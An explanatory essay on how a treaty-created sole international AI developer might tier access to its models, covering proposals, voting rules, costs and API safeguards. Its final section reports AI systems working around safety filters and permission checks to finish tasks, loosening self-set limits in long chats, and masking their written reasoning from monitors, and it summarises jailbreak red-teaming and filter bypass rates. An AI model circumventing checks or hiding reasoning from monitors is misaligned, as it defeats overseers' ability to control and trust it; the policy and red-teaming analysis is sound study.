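# Tiered access to the models of a sole international AI developer

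## What is a sole international AI developer, and what does access to its models mean?

A sole international AI developer is a hypothetical body that states would create by treaty and give the exclusive right to build artificial intelligence models above an agreed level of capability. Everyone else, including companies and governments, would have to stay below that level. The literature review *International AI Institutions* points to an earlier, similar proposal in nuclear policy, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which called for an Atomic Development Authority with a monopoly over nuclear activities. States never created that authority.

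Proposals for an AI version usually set a limit on training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Inspectors can find and count chips and data centres, but they can't do the same for capability. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggested a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations for everyone outside the body. The draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, sets a limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, which nobody may pass without the body's permission. The choice of limit affects access because models below it stay on the open market. Hausenloy and colleagues expect narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, to carry on as before.

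### Why anyone would want only one developer

Arguments for a sole developer usually start from the race between companies and between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building such a system without regard for safety is faster and easier than building a safe one. Rivals trying to finish first would therefore leave less time for safety research and divert money and people from it. A sole developer would have no rivals to race, which is why Forethought wants at least a short monopoly. It thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a critical point could be hugely valuable.

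This only works if no serious developer remains outside the arrangement. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* considers merging only Western projects and finds the effect on racing with China unclear. Pooling computing power might extend the Western lead, but China might centralise in response, and bureaucracy might cancel out the gain. An international body that left out a serious contender would face the same problem.

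Of the reasons for having a sole developer, security bears most directly on access. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies that file and has enough hardware can run and alter the model. If several companies have frontier models, there are several sets of weights to protect, and Forethought lists easier protection of the weights as a benefit of a monopoly. But it concedes that a project involving many governments may be harder to secure than a purely American one. A state that is not allowed to build its own model also has more reason to steal the sole developer's. It is hard to say in the abstract which of these effects is larger.

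According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a national project would concentrate a great deal of power, could undermine democracy at home, and might lead other states to fear for their security and sovereignty. Joint oversight would stop any one government from having sole control of the system, but the joint body would also concentrate power. Forethought, which tentatively favours an international project, lists this among its main hesitations, along with bureaucracy and worse decisions.

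Shared control does not require a monopoly, either. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes that a partnership of "bridge powers" build its own frontier models for sovereignty, security and economic competitiveness. The partnership would be one more competitor. With a sole developer, states would have to give up building such models at all, which is a much larger concession. Access is a large part of what they would get in exchange.

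### A ministry, a drug firm and a student

Suppose the body exists and has built a model that is very good at biology and medicine. A health ministry wants it to sort hospital referrals and forecast demand for vaccines. A drug firm wants it to design molecules. A student wants it to explain why antibiotics stop working.

In training, a program works through enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the model's billions of weights to improve its predictions. The developer can then run the model on request, which is called inference. When the student types a question, machines in a data centre pass the words through the weights and produce an answer one token at a time. Tokens are small units of text, code or images, and many customers of today's AI companies pay by the token, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains.

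None of the three needs a copy of the weights for any of this. The ministry's software can send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and get back only the answers. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* describes how OpenAI offered its early language model GPT-3 in this way, and calls the arrangement structured access. OpenAI kept the model on its own machines and banned certain uses, such as targeted political advertising. It could monitor what customers did and cut off those who broke the rules.

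The drug firm will probably want to fine-tune the model as well as ask it questions. Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The firm might use its own laboratory results so that the model learns the firm's particular chemistry. GPT-3's users could fine-tune on their own data without holding the weights. But fine-tuning changes how a model behaves and can weaken the safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account rules that limit harmful use.

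The three users need different safeguards. The model should answer if the student asks how resistance spreads among bacteria, but refuse if the student asks how to make a pathogen resist every available drug. The drug firm may have a good reason to ask something close to the second question. The basic case for tiers is that a single rule for everyone would either block the firm or help a student who intends harm.

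### Four things a tier can vary

An access tier is a class of users together with what the developer allows them. Each tier sets at least four separate things: which capabilities are open, how much use the developer allows, how deeply the user can examine or alter the model, and who controls the hardware the model runs on. The tiers therefore need not form a single ranking from the public up to governments. The table gives invented but plausible settings for the three users and a safety inspector.

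| User | Capabilities | Amount of use | Depth | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | General help; hazardous biology blocked | Small daily allowance | Inputs and outputs | Developer's |
| Health ministry | General medicine; hazardous biology blocked | Very large and guaranteed | Inputs and outputs | Perhaps a data centre on national soil |
| Drug firm | Advanced molecular design, after vetting | Moderate, paid by use | Fine-tuning through the API | Developer's |
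| Safety inspector | Everything, with safeguards switched off for tests | Small | The model's internal workings | Developer's |

The ministry is allowed more volume than the drug firm but fewer capabilities. The inspector sees more of the model than anyone else but hardly uses it. These settings vary separately because each serves a different purpose. Limits on capabilities are meant to prevent misuse, while limits on volume ration scarce machines. A ministry that processes ten million routine referrals costs more to serve, but the volume doesn't make it more dangerous.

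Deeper access is harder to grant, because the access that lets an outsider check whether a model is safe also brings that outsider closer to copying it. Shevlane frames the research problem as how much of a model's inner functioning a developer can expose without letting an attacker steal the model. He suggests that researchers could send in code for the developer to run on the model, and receive only the results. He also suggests special logins that give researchers deeper access than commercial users get. Both approaches deepen access without changing who controls the hardware.

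Whoever controls the hardware can switch the service off, might see the patient data that passes through it, and might be able to use physical access to extract the weights. Forethought proposes spreading data centres across the founding members and giving the leadership of every founding member access to a kill switch, so that a state could host a data centre without having final control over its machines.

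The four settings are separate choices, but the developer has to consider them together because they interact. If fine-tuning breaks a model's safeguards, a user with permission to fine-tune can also use a blocked capability. A user with a very large allowance can collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. A user who has readable weights on its own machines can choose the other three settings for itself, within the limits of its hardware.

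### Why training is a fixed cost and inference a continuing one

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. The writing costs the same however many people read the book, while the printing bill grows with every reader. In symbols, if training costs *F*, a unit of use costs *c*, and country *i* uses *qᵢ* units, then *n* countries that split the training bill equally and pay for their own use each owe

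*F*/*n* + *c* × *qᵢ*.

The first term, each member's share of the training cost, shrinks as members join. The essay predicts that training costs will reach several billion dollars within a few years. If training cost $5 billion, for example, 50 members would pay $100 million each, and 100 members would pay $50 million each. The second term does not shrink, because each new member adds its own demand to the load on the machines.

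Some of the best evidence on real costs comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the maker of the Claude models filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most $640 million on free access and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use.

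About two thirds of the money went to things other than inference, which seems to count against the idea that inference is the heavy burden. The fixed cost does not depend on the number of users, but it can still be large, and a developer that keeps making new models pays it repeatedly. The serving bill was also low partly because computing power was scarce. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year while the cost of serving customers grew about 2.3 times. Tom's Hardware reads this as a sign of limited supply as well as better efficiency, because the company reports that demand exceeds its computing power.

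The most important detail for a sole developer is that Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Chip time given to the ministry is unavailable to the student, the drug firm, safety tests or training the next model. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that training may take tens of thousands of chips, and that running the trained model in parallel could then yield the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers. He has automated AI researchers in mind. So when training ends, the developer has a large number of chips free and has to choose between serving its members and training another model.

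The body would also have to promise capacity before it knew what anyone needed. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that Anthropic must book much of its computing power years in advance. According to Tom's Hardware, extra capacity at short notice usually costs more per unit when demand exceeds supply. If the body guaranteed a share to every health ministry in the world, it would be making an ongoing commitment of hardware it might not yet own.

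The OECD essay's solution is to share the training and let each country run the model on its own machines. This suits a partnership that is happy to give every member a copy. It is harder for a sole developer that guards the weights for safety, because running the model nationally means putting the weights, in some protected form, on national machines. In deciding who pays for inference, such a developer would soon also have to decide who controls the hardware.

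### What a monopoly changes

Companies already tier access to their models in some form, and they largely write the rules themselves. Shevlane observed that OpenAI decided for itself how GPT-3 could be used, and he suggested giving such decisions to a neutral third party. Customers can tolerate the present arrangement partly because they can switch companies. If one company refuses the drug firm access, the firm can try another, and at worst it ends up with a somewhat weaker model.

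Under a sole developer, no other supplier offers a model at the same level. The next best model is below the legal ceiling and could be much less capable. The student would hardly notice the difference. The drug firm might lose a whole line of research, especially if a competitor has passed the vetting that it failed. A ministry that has rebuilt its hospitals' paperwork around the model is even more exposed. The OECD essay warns that countries relying on foreign AI must accept that access "can be restricted or withdrawn at any time", even though it describes a world with suppliers in both the United States and China. A refusal by the sole developer would be more like a state refusing a licence than a shop declining a customer, so it would need what people expect of licensing: published criteria, reasons and some kind of appeal.

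A sole developer also faces no competitive pressure to release its models. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that competition favours unsafe systems, because connecting a model to the internet and giving it more computing power makes it more capable and easier to sell. Companies do sometimes hold back. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for its products was climbing. But a company that waits risks losing customers to competitors, while a sole developer can wait until it is satisfied with its test results.

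It can also wait far too long to release a model. If it withheld a safe and useful medical model out of excessive caution, because its committees were slow, or because the members who already had the model liked their lead, no competitor would take its customers. Releasing little would also mean learning about its own models more slowly, unless it let in enough outside researchers to compensate. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do.

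Users could not switch to another developer, so they would have to rely on political influence. Member states would have votes, which companies do not give their customers. The drug firm and the student could influence the developer only through their own governments, and people in non-member states would have even less influence.

The monopoly might not last. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that as algorithms improve, smaller training runs will produce more capable models, so outsiders would gradually catch up under a fixed ceiling on computation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how something similar happened to Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which faced domestic competitors in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and was privatised in 2001. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the ceiling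 over time. That would preserve the monopoly, but each reduction would outlaw previously legal training runs and leave users who are refused access with weaker alternatives.

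## What do existing proposals offer members, non-members and companies?

Proposals for a sole international AI developer tend to focus more on who may build advanced AI than on who may use it, but two cover access in enough detail to compare. Hausenloy and colleagues designed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) to share scientific results first and economic gains later. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the satellite organisation, would sell API access, chips and shares, and its voting rules would determine who could change the terms.

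### MAGIC would share results before models

MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for single scientific tasks, like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. MAGIC might, for example, look for a cure for cancer, check that the result posed no safety risk, and then give it to every member. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that passing information to one more country costs little or nothing. That makes equal sharing of results much easier to promise than equal use of a running model.

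In effect, this is a tier that gives no access to the model. It protects the weights very well, but its benefit depends on the user. The drug firm could work from a newly published protein structure, and the health ministry could eventually buy the resulting medicine, but neither could use a published finding to sort next week's hospital referrals. Members would also depend on the consortium's choice of problems. A country whose main health problem is malaria would gain little at first from work on cancer and longevity, and Hausenloy and colleagues describe no procedure for members to set the agenda.

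Some of MAGIC's research would be too risky to share even with members. For example, if its scientists learned to get the abilities of a large, opaque model out of a much smaller one, someone could apply the same technique to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want thorough vetting before MAGIC shares research with other scientists, including those from signatory countries.

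General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged its work safe enough. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that if member states deploy such systems, they should distribute the profits equitably. They leave open whether a member would run its own copy or send requests to servers under MAGIC's control. Remote service would be awkward because they want the facility's hardware isolated from the internet. To offer an API to users such as hospitals and students, MAGIC would probably need a separate site with its own copy of the weights, which would give thieves a second target.

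Hausenloy and colleagues mention in a footnote that some versions of MAGIC might include a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power for remote use whose operators would monitor how much people used and for what. They don't specify who could use the bank, how its capacity would be allocated, or whether users could run MAGIC's own models there. On the narrowest reading, users would run their own programs below the legal ceiling and have no access to the frontier model.

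Joining MAGIC would not give a state a place in the laboratory either. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many states as possible to join the moratorium, but only a few people to do the most advanced research. They would vet scientists for expertise, conflicts of interest and security, with as much international representation as those criteria allow. They think states would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety. This is plausible for a state with no prospect of building frontier models, but a state with a serious AI industry would have to stop its largest training runs immediately in return for later benefits of unspecified size.

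States that refused to sign would be worse off than members. Members would restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to those states, and also to signatories that broke the rules. Companies would mostly take on obligations; cloud providers, for example, would have to block training runs above the permitted size.

The full paper contains no rule on who may use MAGIC's general-purpose models, at what price or in what quantity. It sets no terms for outside researchers who want to examine the models and no rule on whether the weights may ever leave the facility. Hausenloy and colleagues call for a mechanism to distribute the benefits but do not design one.

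### Founders, buyers and countries in good standing

Forethought's draft has nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries could buy in later, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion. China would be invited. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, though Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei". *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same plan, concedes in a footnote that this arrangement underrepresents most of the world's population, but suggests that the United States might not accept less influence.

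Members would contribute money, goods or services. Any member allowed to train above the draft's ceiling would also have to let the body check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research.

A country that doesn't join can still be in good standing. It must verifiably have made no attempt to train above the ceiling without permission, and it must not have launched cyber attacks or other aggression against members. In return it gets

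- a fraction of the profits and a fair share of newly valuable resources;
- the right to buy API access to models that the body has chosen to open up;
- the right to trade in products that AI develops;
- a promise that nobody will use the body's AI to violate its sovereignty.

Countries that fail the test lose all of this, and the members cut them out of AI-related trade.

Forethought's summary offers "cheap restricted API access", but the draft treaty offers only the ability to purchase access and sets no price. The body would also choose which models to make available, so a country could follow every rule and still be unable to buy access to the model its health ministry wanted.

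Members get everything that countries in good standing get, plus profits in proportion to their investment, a say in decisions, and the right to buy frontier chips. They do not get better access to the models. As far as the draft specifies, a ministry in Canada and a ministry in a non-member country in good standing would buy the same API service, and neither would have a guaranteed volume of use. Chips are a poor substitute for that guarantee, because a member can't run the body's model on them without the weights, though it could run older or smaller models.

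Under the draft, companies and individuals could buy shares, which would pay part of the profits but carry no votes and no special access to the models. The drug firm could therefore own part of the developer and still be refused advanced molecular design. The company that wins the contract to build the models would be an exception, because its engineers would presumably handle the weights during training. The body would own the resulting models, but its members could vote to transfer the intellectual property, and the right to commercialise it, to a private firm.

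Forethought's draft has no separate tier for vetted users or outside researchers, but its preamble commits the body to models that cannot help rogue actors with catastrophic plans and that nobody could realistically make unsafe. If applied strictly, this commitment would block the drug firm's borderline questions as well as a terrorist's. It is also hard to reconcile with the release of weights, which the draft allows members to vote for.

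### Could the United States decide alone?

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages. Shareholders would vote in proportion to their equity, except that companies and individuals would have no vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and whether a non-member is in good standing, would need two thirds.

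With 52%, the United States wins every ordinary vote by itself and can block anything. Forethought accepts this for feasibility and speed, but wants real limits on American power over major decisions. Those limits would exist if countries bought all the shares on sale and every share carried a vote. The United States would then need another 14⅔ percentage points to reach two-thirds, and the other founders' 15 points would be only just enough.

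The result changes when companies buy shares. Suppose the count leaves out non-voting equity, and let *V* be the number of percentage points that do carry votes. The American share of the vote is then

52/*V*,

which reaches two thirds once *V* falls to 78. If companies bought all 23 points, *V* would be 77 and the United States would have 52/77, or 67.5%. It could pass a major decision alone.

Companies might not need to buy anything. The shares go on sale in stages, so at the start many or all of the 23 points would have no owner and presumably no vote. The United States could begin with the same 67.5% and would keep its two-thirds majority until other countries bought more than one point.

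It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. These countries are not members, and Forethought would give seats on the board of governors only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among the countries in good standing and half by population. If 150 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03 percentage points from the equal half. The table shows how much depends on these two unsettled points.

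| Who buys the 23% | Do good-standing shares vote? | Voting equity (*V*) | US share of votes | Two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

If good-standing shares have no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points to bring *V* down to 78. If "two thirds" instead meant two thirds of all equity, voting or not, the United States would always need 14⅔ points of support from others. The draft doesn't define "two thirds", but could do so in one sentence.

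As a second safeguard, the summary of Forethought's plan also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to any major decision. With nine founders, that means six, so the United States would need the agreement of five others however large its share of the vote, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share. It also omits the summary's plan to split custody of the encrypted weights among the founders.

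Taken literally, the treaty could let one country decide when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and which countries may buy access. Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so the other founders could not add the missing condition later without American consent. This looks more like a drafting mistake than a hidden intention, and Forethought warns that many of its specifics are probably wrong, but the treaty, not the summary, would bind states.

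Even the full set of safeguards leaves much for the United States to decide. The list of major decisions does not include API prices, the volume each country may buy or the standards for vetting users, although a health ministry would notice a change in any of these long before it noticed a vote on the treaty. Unless the body treated them as part of deployment, they would be ordinary decisions, which 52% is enough to settle.

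The author has also grown less sure of the idea. In another footnote to the newsletter version, he says he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He also gives more weight to the possibility that AI improving its own software will have fairly muted effects. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly.

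### Plans in which other developers remain

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a Frontier AI Collaborative in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. This international partnership of governments and companies would develop advanced AI or buy access from existing developers, and supply it to countries that the market serves badly. Commercial models may handle a country's languages poorly or cost too much, and companies that fear imitation may restrict access so tightly that nobody can build socially useful applications on their models. The Collaborative would set equitable prices and pay for education and infrastructure. One precedent they cite is Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines in low-income countries.

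Ho and colleagues are not confident that this would be a good use of development money, because there are much more basic obstacles than lack of access. A ministry whose hospitals keep paper records, for example, gets little benefit from a cheap API. A sole developer would face the same difficulty, and neither MAGIC nor Intelsat for AGI sets aside money to address it.

More speculatively, they suggest offering membership and safe technology to states that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. This resembles Forethought's good standing, but the offer is worth less without a monopoly, since a state that refuses can still buy from a company. More powerful models would be more valuable as a reward but also more dangerous to share. Ho and colleagues worry that users could imitate a widely deployed model and that attackers could copy weights from the systems that serve it. They would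 restrict the movement of weights and might exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, though those may be the states whose membership matters most to the agreement.

The blueprint for mid-sized powers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the most generous offer to companies. Firms in member countries would get guaranteed, cheap access to the partnership's models, and could specialise in applications and in post-training, the further training that adapts a general model to particular work. Post-training requires more access than sending questions and receiving answers, but the notes to the blueprint leave the founding members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these. Another note suggests that access could grow with each member's contribution of money, computing power, data or talent. The blueprint concentrates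 on training and leaves the deployment of models to the members, so it does not specify how much access is guaranteed.

The blueprint also argues that a single state can withhold a model with little resistance at home, whereas partners with different strategic interests would find a blanket refusal harder to sustain. Under a monopoly, this probably holds for disputes among members, but it is less reassuring for non-members, because partners who disagree about much else may all prefer to keep their lead.

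Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, restate the case for such a partnership after a US order cut Europe off from an Anthropic cybersecurity model for nearly three weeks in June 2026. They want members to have guaranteed access and a say in how the partnership trains and controls its models. They argue that a country that only buys access gives up any say over whether training rewards honesty or reinforces bad behaviour. Countries in good standing under Forethought's plan would be in roughly that position, unless their 10% turned out to carry votes. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), addressed to the G7 group of rich democracies, recommends starting smaller, with a shared computing cluster for public-interest research. Participants would receive computing capacity before the partnership had any model to share.

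### Laboratories and slower timetables

In *A Joint International AI Lab*, researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, look for precedents in Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025). They also discuss how to prevent leaks and respond to global threats. A pathogen laboratory lets trained people in and keeps the samples there. An AI laboratory on the same pattern would favour resident researchers over remote users, though it could still share findings with outsiders. CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a treaty with three objectives: distributing global benefits, reducing risks and making legitimate decisions. Separate protocols would then deal with the most urgent issues.

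*A Narrow Path* would have countries wait longer. Its opening measures aim to stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for 20 years. The next phase builds international institutions that can survive geopolitical rivalry, and the plan turns to the science of transformative AI under human control only after that. The main benefit to a country that signed early would be protection from AI developed by others.

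*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes an international body that could halt dangerous activity by restricting access to the computing power and models it controls. States would have their own ways to intervene, including collective off-switches, partly to stop that body from becoming tyrannical.

The table below compares the four plans that come closest to setting terms of access.

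| Plan | API use | Capacity | Research access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Not stated | Remote computing from a compute bank, in some versions; users not stated | Selected scientists inside; vetted results for members | Not stated |
| Intelsat for AGI | On sale to members and countries in good standing, for models the body opens up | Members may buy frontier chips; share of the body's own capacity not stated | Not stated | Release by a two-thirds vote; the summary also requires two thirds of founders |
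| Frontier AI Collaborative | Equitably priced access for underserved countries, perhaps tied to joining a governance regime | Not stated | A head start for experts studying threats from other AI systems | Restrictions on movement; holders not stated |
| Mid-sized powers' blueprint | Guaranteed, cheap access for members' firms; form undecided | Left to members | Findings shared among members; research partners possible | Undecided; licensing assumed, open release possible |

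## How does serving a model through an API keep it under control?

Most plans that offer states or firms any use of a frontier model would do so through an API. These plans assume that a developer can let people use a model without handing it over. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains how that could work and divides the controls a developer needs into two kinds.

Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. A developer can implement them in software, by training the model to refuse some requests or filtering its answers, or through procedures. Shevlane imagines a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, but that would also make the model worse at ordinary health questions. It could instead leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis.

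The second kind, controls on modification and reproduction, stops users from altering the model or building their own version. These controls protect the use controls, which users can easily remove from a published model or any other copy. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to do what it used to refuse, then pass it to people the developer turned away. Someone with the training code and data can repeat the training without the safety steps.

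### Why partial disclosure does not work

Shevlane argues that a developer can't publish enough about a model for good uses while holding back what bad uses need, because the design of a model is practical know-how that serves both. Anyone who knows enough to run the model can use it for any purpose. Selective release does work for facts. A hospital, for example, can release one test result and keep the rest of a patient's record private.

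His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate anything with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

Shevlane adds that a developer can't take back information it has shared, even if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected or another technology later makes it so. Recipients can also easily pass the information on, he argues. A sole developer that shared a design with a hundred member states would be relying on the security of the weakest of them.

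The argument is strongest for weights and training code. Shevlane accepts that some information, such as broad findings about how a model works, has high social value and does little to help anyone copy the model. A developer that uses an API still has to separate good uses from bad, but it can do so one request at a time, knowing who is asking and what they asked before, and it can change the rules later.

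### One request from a health ministry

Suppose the health ministry wants the model to search its hospital referral software for security flaws. This is a hard case because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

The ministry's software sends each request with a secret key that identifies its account. The developer can then refuse requests without a valid key and hold the account holder responsible for the rest. But the developer can't tell who is using the key, so a thief's requests look the same as the ministry's. The model is a poor substitute for this check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

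The service then checks what the account's tier allows, which is called its entitlement. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users have direct access to Mythos. Fable looks for flaws in source code, the form that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which vendors often ship software. Anthropic reasons that attackers are more likely to lack the source code. The ministry can therefore have its own programs checked, but if a vendor supplied the referral system only as a binary, the ministry would need a higher tier to check it, even though its purpose is just as legitimate. An entitlement also can't stop misuse within a tier, and the service can't tell from source code whether the user owns it.

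An input filter checks requests for signs of harm. Fable's filter has two stages. A probe that takes little compute monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags as related to cybersecurity. On most interfaces, an older, weaker model answers blocked requests. An input filter can catch openly harmful requests, but it has much less evidence when the text doesn't reveal the user's purpose, and it will also block some harmless work.

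If the request reaches the model, the model may still refuse all or part of it because of its training. It can explain a flaw and write the fix while declining to write an attack. But training makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and Anthropic's reviewers found that in long conversations Mythos 5.1 sometimes loosened a limit it had already set.

Shevlane's account is about users who try to get round the controls, but a model that runs programs for the ministry may also do so without any encouragement. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks to finish a user's task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. OpenAI admits in its *Safety overview* (2026) that these monitors have limits, because Astra is better than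 its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The monitors also have a "significant compute cost", using computing power that could otherwise serve users.

An output filter checks each answer before the ministry receives it, so it can catch harmful content that an innocent-looking question produced. This check doesn't cover what the ministry later does with a harmless answer, or what it combines the answer with.

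Logging exchanges lets the developer look for patterns across them. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy describes a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question might be innocent, but together they could point to an attack. A log lets the developer close the account and repair the filter after a harmful answer, but it doesn't prevent the first one.

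The last control, a rate limit, caps the number of requests in a given period, and a service would normally check it before running the model. It slows down repeated attempts and the bulk collection of answers for distillation, in which someone trains a new model on them. But a rate limit can't prevent a single dangerous answer, and a user can largely avoid it if the identity check lets them hold many accounts. The ministry needs a high limit to search a large program, and a thief who stole its key would get the same limit.

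### Why repeated attempts matter

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of such requests. Suppose the model wrongly complies with a fraction *m* of harmful requests, and the filters miss a fraction *f* of the resulting answers. If the two kinds of failure are independent, each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = *mf*, and the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

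1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share Astra failed to refuse, *m*, is therefore 0.085. If the filters missed 1% of those requests, an invented figure, the chance *p* that any one attempt succeeds would be 0.00085. The chance of at least one success would be about 1.7% in twenty attempts, but 57% in a thousand. Closing an account after a few suspicious requests can therefore matter as much as a better filter.

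The assumption of independence favors the developer, because skilled attackers look for an approach that defeats both layers at once instead of retrying at random. OpenAI tries to make *m* smaller for accounts it judges to be higher risk by having Astra refuse a wider range of their requests.

### Fine-tuning without handing over the weights

With fine-tuning, the drug firm would not have to describe thousands of laboratory results in its questions. It would upload the results through the API, and the developer would train a variant of the model on them that only the firm could use. Shevlane describes this as modification at arm's length and suggests that the developer vet each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds.

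The vetting has to be separate from the checks on ordinary requests, because the developer ran its earlier safety tests on the original model and the results may not hold for the variant. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied a related safeguard in openly released protein models: leaving hazardous material out of the training data. It found this effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. An API user has less freedom than someone who holds the weights, but can still try to supply the missing hazardous material.

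The developer would need to inspect the firm's fine-tuning examples and then test the finished variant, because examples that look harmless can still make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Filters that run as separate models would still work on the variant, but a probe that reads the model's internal activity might need recalibrating, because fine-tuning changes that activity. These checks take time for each variant, so the developer could not offer fine-tuning as freely as ordinary use of the model. Inspecting the examples would also expose the firm's unpublished chemistry to the developer's staff or software.

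### How well do the safeguards hold?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though the work was taking longer. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the later of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the earlier one. Davies (2025), who leads the AISI red team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

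Davies reports that getting past the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably safer, since capability scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's view that the differences usually come from how much effort and resource a company puts into its defences. A sole developer would have the resources to build strong defences, but no competitor whose better results might embarrass it into doing so.

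Filters have improved as well. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty that offered outside testers money for finding weaknesses in a filtered model. The organisers told the testers how the system was built and asked them to find a universal jailbreak, using ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The paper reports that no tester found one in an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

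*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needed 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts to get past it. They found one serious weakness, if the published rate is per thousand attempts. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, so a ministry sending ten million typical requests would have about 5,000 refused.

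A health ministry's requests are not typical, though. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes much broader filters, covering cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation. They intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. This per-session rate isn't directly comparable with the per-request rate, but the main change is that the filters cover more subjects. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. A service with a low average rate of intervention could therefore still be nearly useless to the drug firm and frustrating for a student of antibiotics.

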